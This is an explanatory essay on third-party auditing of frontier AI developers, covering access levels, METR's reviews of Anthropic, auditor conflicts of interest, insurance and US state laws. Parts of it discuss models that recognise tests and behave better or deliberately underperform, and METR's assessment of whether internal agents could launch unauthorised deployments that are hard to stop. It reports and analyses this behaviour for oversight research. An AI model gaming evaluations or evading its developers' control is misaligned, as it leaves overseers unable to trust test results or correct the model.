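Auditors can prove through queries that a model has an ability, such as writing a working attack on a well-defended system, by getting it to do so. A failed attempt does not prove that the model lacks the ability, because a better request or better tools might have succeeded. A refusal does not prove it either, since the model may still be able to write the attack. Auditors therefore often ask for a version with its safeguards off, which shows what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed.

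METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, with query access for ten business days. It used five tasks to measure how far the model could speed up AI research, and took no payment. Anthropic could edit METR's summary. METR called the work preliminary and said it was not meant to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policy, so this was an evaluation, and citing it as an audit would be misleading.

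Query access puts the least at risk, but it still carries some danger. Someone who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation of the model, and anyone who steals the auditor's password gets everything the auditor could reach. The theft is much more serious if the auditor had access to a version without safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI that Google supported, lists both dangers among seven security risks of outside access.

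Reasoning traces are the text that many models write while they work through a problem. They can show whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked a skill or because it did not really try, which the final answer might not reveal. They are not a complete record of how a model reached its answer, and they are less useful if the developer has trained the model to make its reasoning look good. Developers are reluctant to share them because a competitor could train its own model on them.

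An auditor with access to the weights can retrain the model slightly to see whether a hidden ability emerges, or study its internal activity for signs of deliberate underperformance. These methods give the auditor better evidence but not proof, because researchers cannot yet read a model's intentions from its weights. This is also the most dangerous access to give, because the weights could leak and an auditor who can alter a model could sabotage it. The usual precaution is to have the auditor work on the developer's premises or in a secure computing environment that protects both sides' secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, but as of January 2026 only with small models not in commercial use.

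Full access to a model reveals little about how the company behaves, so the auditor also needs the company's records and conversations with its staff, as an internal audit team does. Suppose Tarn's chips ran for ten million hours last year, but the work it declared used only seven million. The auditor would ask about the other three million and might discover a model that Tarn had never mentioned. Interviews are a good way to find where practice differs from policy. An engineer might say, for instance, that people usually sign the release checklist after the release. This evidence is limited because the company often chooses which records to hand over, and staff may be careful about what they tell someone their chief executive hired.

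Records can also expose trade secrets, which worries developers even more if the auditor also works for a rival. An attacker may learn from incident reports where the defences are weak. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Hurel and colleagues would give evaluators only the access their task requires, and only for a limited time, because a forgotten account can stay open after the job ends.

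### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits from 1 to 4 by how much confidence the findings deserve. The grade does not measure the developer's safety, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are terrible. The costs in the table are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could detect | What it could miss | Cost |
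|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions; some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; policies that staff do not follow | Hidden training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
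| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; the right to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion; corrupted monitoring systems | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

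At level 1, the auditor largely takes the company's word. At level 2, it relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it and that the areas it sampled resemble the rest. Level 3 is the first that could catch most deliberate concealment. Level 4 borrows from arms control, where each side must allow for the possibility that the other will cheat.

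Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because it matched best practice in January 2026, so developers could start immediately. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier, whose models are likely to pose new dangers first. They expected it to become feasible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect secrets. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment.

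These recommendations depend heavily on what is feasible. Neither level 1 nor level 2 would reliably catch a developer that set out to deceive its auditor, which is a serious limitation when a bad result could delay a very valuable product. The main obstacles are probably finding enough people who can do the work and finding developers willing to show them everything. Money is a smaller obstacle, because $1 million for an audit is tiny compared with what frontier developers raise from investors.

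### Four companies in one month

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) illustrates how much an outside audit depends on the terms of access. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents these companies used internally could start running on their own, without anyone's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved what it could disclose, METR wrote a public report. The public report ran to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

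METR assessed the companies rather than any single model, using a process it designed to repeat regularly. Its *Progress Report* (2026) argues that this is much more promising than assessing one model at its release, at least for the danger that a model will pursue goals nobody intended. That seems right, because staff start using a model before the public does.

No company could block the public report. Each company received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to the companies' comments. But the companies could redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective judgement.

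A company could also leave the pilot without the public knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its information. Four companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and dropped out. METR's home page names Amazon as a past partner in piloting risk assessments. This may refer to separate work, but outsiders cannot be sure because the pilot's terms allowed companies to leave privately.

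METR had to accept some of the companies' claims without verifying them. For example, the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR used those statements to judge how far people could rely on reasoning traces, but verifying the statements would have required closely examining the training records. A company that chooses what to share can also omit information, and an assessment of this length could not rule that out. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

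METR also says that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these choices makes them more credible. But a customer choosing between the four companies would have wanted a comparison.

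METR concluded that internal agents at the time could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop. The pilot falls between levels 1 and 2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. METR saw raw reasoning and looked beyond individual models, but its review was brief and relied a good deal on what the companies told it.

METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. On 5 December its home page listed newer work, including an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but no second Frontier Risk Report. One could still appear before the end of the year, but the first report describes models that are now about nine months old.

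### A survey of 16 employees

An outsider can also learn a lot by asking how a company reached one conclusion. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

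The survey's most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was that this was unlikely, meaning a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low. The survey also asked about capabilities that Anthropic did not "expect to see", which may have nudged staff towards low answers.

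Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

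METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible report of it doing so. METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the company's evidence alone. This is a problem for audits before a release, because there is no evidence from public use yet when the company has to decide.

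METR handled Anthropic's right of reply well. It shared a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished reviews on 27 April. One assessed Anthropic's report as written, and the other allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, including to the miscount. METR published both, so readers can see what difference the corrections made. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not. It had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. The companies in the Frontier Risk Report pilot could withdraw without drawing that attention.

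### More access and more redaction

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. The team can see evidence that the company considers too sensitive to publish, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team has six members, with company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. American regulators have long had similar arrangements at nuclear plants and the largest banks, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

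The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still freely share its main conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but cannot check the conclusions themselves.

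METR's access revealed a difference between the private and public versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version put the acceleration below the threshold's factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but the difference is still important because the public version made the company seem further from its threshold.

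Another METR review from the same autumn deserves much less confidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under an older agreement that let the company veto or redact their review, though it did neither. The two METR reviews came within three weeks of each other, and readers can tell that their terms differed only because each review states them at the top.

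### Models that recognise a test

A model may be able to detect that someone is testing it. Volkswagen created a similar problem when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner until it was over. Nobody has to program this into a model, because it can learn to distinguish artificial tasks from real ones. It may then behave better than usual, or do worse than it could on a dangerous task. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence if the model recognised the test. METR (2026) raised this issue in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

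If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more tests does not correct the auditor's estimate. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in one out of every 100 ordinary tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests should expect to see about one violation instead of ten, and will put the rate at a tenth of its true value. Running 10,000 tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the true rate.

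This is particularly bad for a point-in-time audit, which consists largely of staged tests. Reasoning traces help if the model writes that it suspects a test, but the absence of such a remark proves little. Auditors with access to a model's internals can look for deliberate underperformance, a check that Brundage and colleagues include at level 2. In January 2026 they thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could plan very sophisticated efforts to undermine an audit, and that minimum period has now passed.

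Records of ordinary work are probably a better remedy. A model doing real jobs for Tarn's engineers has less reason to treat any given job as a test. OpenAI's pre-release tests missed failures in its long-horizon model that the company found only after staff began using it. An auditor who stays for a year can read such records as they accumulate, but one who comes for three weeks before a release will have very few.

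## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who stays at Tarn for a year depends on Tarn for a year's income. If Tarn dislikes the report, it can hire someone else next time. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, write that in every market they know of, the audited company hires its auditor directly. They ran an experiment to find out what happens when the company can't do this.

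### What a strict report costs the auditor

A company that wants a clean report can ask around before it hires an auditor, so an auditor known for leniency wins more work from its current client and from others. A lenient auditor that has already decided on its conclusion can also skip most of the tests and charge less than a competitor that runs them.

Auditors can become lenient without taking a bribe or deliberately lying. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. Tarn's auditor would have plenty of room for bias, because it would have to decide whether safeguards that lasted nine hours are "adequate".

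Auditors also have reasons not to pass a developer that should fail. If a false pass is discovered, the auditor may lose its reputation and its other clients, and people who relied on the report may sue. An inspector may re-examine the work, and a licensing body may ban the auditor. All these deterrents depend on somebody discovering the false pass. That is a serious weakness in AI, because a model with poor safeguards may go for years without causing a disaster, and until then a lenient auditor looks as good as a strict one. Lawsuits have a further weakness, because a small auditor would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims of a catastrophe.

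A lenient audit mostly harms the people who rely on its report. Suppose that 100 developers are audited, 20 are in breach of their safety rules, and the 80 compliant ones always pass. An auditor who catches 80% of breaches passes 4 of the 20, so 4 of the 84 developers that pass, or about 5%, are in breach. An auditor who catches only 20% passes 16 of them, so 16 of the 96 that pass, or about 17%, are in breach. That is close to the 20% rate among all the developers, so a customer learns very little from the lenient auditor's pass.

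Outsiders can't easily tell whether an auditor is strict or lenient. If each of five developers independently has a one-in-five chance of being in breach, all five will pass a strict audit about 42% of the time and a lenient one about 82% of the time. Seeing all five pass is some reason to suspect that the auditor is lenient, but outsiders would need many more audits to be confident.

### The experiment in Gujarat

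In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories that could pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory hired a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator.

Many auditors in the scheme were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. This happened even though the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

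Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants, starting in 2009. They changed the audit system for about half the plants, chosen at random. Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants again without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

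Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors mostly reported narrow passes, which were less likely to attract attention than very good results. 73% of their particle readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

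The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come only from attracting honest auditors. The new system did not end false reporting, since particle readings at its plants still clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

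About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped.

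Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely acted on small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to cut pollution, even if its auditor reported honestly. Better audits of AI developers would probably also reduce mainly the most dangerous breaches if regulators punished only those.

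The trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, re-checks and accuracy pay, because each plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, an auditor who faced re-checks would still profit from a reputation for leniency. There is weaker evidence on two of the parts, from comparisons that were not randomised. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors who had recently had a surprise re-check at a plant under the old system reported more accurately at such plants. The Gujarat trial therefore does not prove that paying auditors from a central pool would work on its own.

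AI auditing would be harder to reform in this way. A college can measure a chimney again after ten days and expect a similar answer, but a second AI auditor can repeat a test only if Tarn has kept the exact model, settings and tools, and may still disagree about what the results mean. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, many more than could currently audit a frontier developer, and a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House accord had no enforcement mechanism.

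### Enron and the rating agencies

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000 Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron, slightly more than half of it for work other than the audit. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client. They noted that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an in-house expert at Andersen, had objected to Enron's accounting. In March, after Enron complained, Andersen took him off the account.

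Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, turned out to have shredded documents about the company. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, so the firm had far more to lose than to gain from indulging it. But Andersen's Houston office and the partner who ran the Enron account depended on Enron much more than the firm as a whole did. An audit firm's reputation therefore protects the public only if the firm can control the people whose careers depend on a single client.

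Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation with the power to decide who may audit public companies, to inspect auditors' work and to fine them. Most of its money came from a levy on public companies, so auditors could not threaten its funding. Congress also restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) warns that selling both services to the same company would also be a serious conflict of interest in AI. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked Congress to make companies change their audit firm periodically as well, but Congress declined, and companies continued to pay their own auditors.

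Inspection seems to have helped. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whose governments let the board inspect them with those whose governments did not. Auditors open to inspection were more willing to report that a client might fail or had weak controls. But KPMG, one of the four large firms that remained after Andersen's collapse, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, with the help of former board employees it had hired. Surprise visits like those in Gujarat would not work if auditors had such advance notice. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over the lists and over cheating on training exams.

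Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, provide an even cleaner comparison. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. Moody's then began to charge bond issuers instead, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's.

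Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many bundles of mortgage debt that later collapsed. The agencies did not always lack expertise. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged such products more accurately than the team closer to the business. The size of the disagreement between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

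The reforms were modest. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge for their work up front, which made it harder for an issuer to withhold payment until it liked the rating. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a public board that would assign an agency to rate certain new securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never set up the board.

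### When there are only five clients

A specialist firm whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get a fifth of its income from each. That is too much under accountants' codes of ethics. Under the international code, an audit firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for two years in a row should normally have an outside accountant review its work before the firm gives its opinion. After five years, the firm normally has to resign. Britain's limit for listed clients is 10%. If all its clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to stay within the international limit and ten for the British one.

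A little arithmetic shows why the number of clients matters. Let V be the value of one client's future fees, n the number of clients and p the chance that someone discovers a false pass. If a strict report loses the client, it costs the auditor V. If a false pass that comes to light loses every client, its expected cost is p × n × V. An auditor that cares only about money will therefore be strict only if

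p × n > 1.

A discovery rate just above 1% is enough to deter misconduct by an auditor with 100 clients, but the rate has to be above 20% for an auditor with five. Fines and the auditor's conscience would lower the required rate, while a developer that hinted at other rewards would raise it.

Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a limit on fees from one client, but they say the right limit is not obvious. A strict 15% rule would exclude most specialists and send the work to large accounting or cybersecurity firms with plenty of other income. Those firms may know less about frontier models. They could also repeat Andersen's mistake, because a small AI team inside a huge firm might still depend on one developer. Measuring dependence for the team as well as for the firm would make sense.

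Non-profit auditors can work without payment, as METR did when it tested Claude Opus 5.5. But Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still think its future access depends on favourable findings. That fear can be as strong as the fear of losing a fee, because an evaluator can't work if no developer gives it access. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relationships affected what it published about four developers.

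Shares and job prospects also create conflicts of interest. Tech Policy Press notes that assessors who used to work for a developer usually can't sell their shares until some time has passed. An assessor may also hope to work for the company later. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of conflicts and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it has audited. A long waiting period would reduce the number of people available in a field with few experts, but without one a developer could reward a favorable report with a job.

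In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, proposed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Under these conditions, developers would not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, those organisations would do no other significant business with developers, and no payment would depend on the findings. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) replies that the forum's own members have close ties to the industry and to charities linked to effective altruism. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

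The forum also has a more detailed standard, which requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The forum could close most of these gaps by asking for more disclosure. The gaps do not show that any particular finding was biased. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey is evidence that a well-connected evaluator can still embarrass a developer, though outsiders cannot know how many criticisms evaluators decided not to make.

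Donors have their own interests in auditing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, founded a non-profit institute to promote audits. Fortune (2026) reports that the institute has taken money from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. Brundage says these donors want more accountability. The AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI, also funds the institute and would benefit if customers demanded audits.

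### Remedies that change the auditor's incentives

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | The developer cannot shop for leniency | The auditor may still want a job or other work from the developer |
| Pooled fees | The fee does not depend on the conclusion | The developer may still choose the auditor |
| Rotation | No client offers an endless stream of fees | A name for leniency still attracts the next client |
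| Public re-checks | False reports are more likely to come to light | Someone has to preserve the evidence and find a second expert team |
| Mandatory insurance | An assessor that underestimates the risk loses its own money | The insurer may be unable to pay for the worst losses |

Rotation alone looks the weakest of these. Gujarat already limited each audit firm to three years at a plant, and nearly a third of the readings were still false passes. Rotation also discards what an auditor has learned about a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an authority might assign auditors for longer than a year where this knowledge is hard to acquire, as in financial auditing.

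Combining pooled funding, random assignment and repeat testing would be fairly cheap for frontier AI. Five developers could each pay $1 million a year into a pool through a compulsory levy like the one that funds FINRA. A public body would draw an auditor for each developer from an approved list and keep the pairing for two or three years. A second team would then repeat a random fifth of the important tests. If an auditor had falsified three of them, the second team would have about a 49% chance of repeating at least one, well above the 20% needed to deter an auditor with five clients. The hard part would be finding enough qualified auditors to keep the draw unpredictable. If there were only two, a developer could guess which one it would get and try to win over both.

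The White House accord includes none of this. Its signatories choose their own auditors. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells such audits and might gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is still a good one.

The companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December but have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their safety controls in place, according to Stan. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January, so executives could pick the auditor before the committee has met. Letting the committee choose would be a small improvement that needs no new law, though its members would still owe their loyalty to the company.

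Many proposals for regulating AI rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess developers. Under most of these proposals, the developer would choose among competing IVOs and pay the one it chose. Competition could make IVOs faster and more skilled, but it could also make them more lenient. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than mandatory ones. Fathom thinks checks for catastrophic risks should be mandatory.

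### Making an insurer pay for a bad assessment

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, mainly criticizes letting developers choose their own independent verification organization (IVO). It proposes that the law require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer could lose its own money if it underestimated the risk.

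Suppose Tarn has to buy $10 billion of cover. If the chance of a disaster that uses all of it is 1% a year, the insurer needs an annual premium of at least $100 million. If Tarn has cut its tests and the true chance is 3%, the insurer needs at least $300 million. An insurer that believes a flattering report and charges only $100 million will lose $200 million a year on average, whereas a lenient auditor would still keep its fee.

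The insurer would also have a reason to hire its own auditor. This could be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because the auditor would then work for a company that wants to know the truth. Reddy describes a similar practice among American nuclear insurers, which sent engineers to inspect plants, recommended improvements and set premiums that rewarded safety.

Rare disasters weaken this discipline, because an insurer can misjudge the risk for years without noticing. If the chance of a claim is 3% each year, an insurer has about a 74% chance of going ten years without one. Managers who charged too little for the risk could collect their bonuses and leave before a claim arrived. Developers would look for insurers that undercharge, just as they might look for lenient auditors. A public authority would therefore have to check that insurers held enough capital and forbid developers to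 rely on insurers they own.

Insurers also lack information they need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how customers govern them or whether the claimed controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and cyber insurers never developed a good way to verify such things. This evidence is mainly about businesses that use AI, and an insurer could refuse to cover a frontier developer that did not open its records. But the insurer would still need someone who could interpret them, so compulsory insurance would increase demand for skilled auditors.

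Some insurers may prefer fighting claims to preventing harm. A post published by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) raises this concern, although its author works for an AI insurance start-up. The author asks whether insurers will spread good practices or merely use legal manoeuvres to shield their customers from liability.

### Losses larger than the company

A company cannot pay out more than it owns. If a disaster would cause a loss L with probability p, and the company's assets are A, the most it can expect to pay is

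p × (the smaller of L and A).

Suppose an AI developer has $20 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a $200 billion disaster. The total expected cost is $2 billion a year, but the developer's share is only $200 million, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $20 billion. A safeguard that costs $500 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the total expected cost by $1 billion a year but the developer's share by only $100 million, so a developer that cared only about profit would not buy it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because a court cannot make it pay in full.

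Compulsory insurance can correct this if the cover is large enough and the premium falls when Tarn becomes safer. The safeguard would be worth buying only if Tarn's assets and cover together exceeded $100 billion, which means at least $80 billion of cover. No insurer is likely to risk that much on a single AI company. If the law required only $5 billion of cover, Tarn would still ignore most of the danger.

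The American nuclear industry goes further by sharing the cost. Each plant buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every reactor owner must contribute. The two layers together provide about $16 billion. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost nearly $200 billion, so even this scheme would cover less than a tenth of such a disaster. Reddy notes that a government backstop covers damage beyond the shared pool.

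*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making frontier developers collectively liable for catastrophic damage, partly to encourage them to monitor one another. This would give Tarn's rival a reason to object if Tarn cut its tests. It would also make careful companies pay for damage caused by careless ones, and the losses could far exceed what a handful of developers can contribute.

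Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from investors, who put up cash in advance, collect regular payments and lose the cash if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of such cover as a condition of a developer's licence. Because a separate fund holds the cash, investors cannot fail to pay when the disaster comes. But the entire catastrophe bond market, which mostly covers natural disasters, was worth somewhat more than $50 billion in 2025, less than Tarn alone would need.

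Governments can absorb larger losses than any insurer. Trout (2024) proposes that developers of models above a certain size buy insurance from the government at a price that depends on their risk. The government could then reward safety directly. It would still need honest risk assessments to set the price, which developers would lobby to keep low.

None of these schemes could cover the worst cases that frontier developers warn about. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, and an engineered pandemic could be worse. Trout notes that even governments are judgment-proof against existential risks, because such a disaster might leave no government to pay and nobody to compensate. For dangers of that size, an honest audit is valuable only if someone acts on it before the disaster.

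## Laws that require audits or license auditors

In most places, frontier developers can still choose whether to have an outside audit. Illinois will require the largest ones to have one every year starting in 2028, under the first American state law to require an annual audit. California and New York require developers to follow their own published safety rules but do not require an audit. California has also begun to regulate the auditors.

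### A company's own rules, enforceable by the state

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to the summary of existing law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law lists subjects the framework must cover, such as capability thresholds and protection of the weights, but the developer decides where to set the thresholds and how much protection is enough. The developer must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

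New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to resemble SB 53. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and a repeat violation can carry a $3 million penalty.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Officials in both states therefore rely mainly on developers' own documents and compliance reports. The law firm Cooley notes this weakness in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

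These laws are self-regulation backed by the state, because the developer writes the rules and is the first to judge whether it has followed them. In 1982, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a similar system called enforced self-regulation, in which a public agency had to approve each company's rules before they took effect. California and New York do not require this approval, so a weak framework is lawful as long as it covers the subjects listed in the law.

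Developers have a reason to promise less if a state can fine them for breaking their promises. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The separation may let Anthropic be more ambitious in the voluntary policy, but it also means the state probably would not enforce the policy that outsiders have studied most closely.

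### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. It closely follows the California and New York laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. But its annual audit requirement goes significantly further than either, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

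The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an audit only of companies that meet two conditions. They must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They and their affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore build a very powerful model without needing an audit.

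The act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

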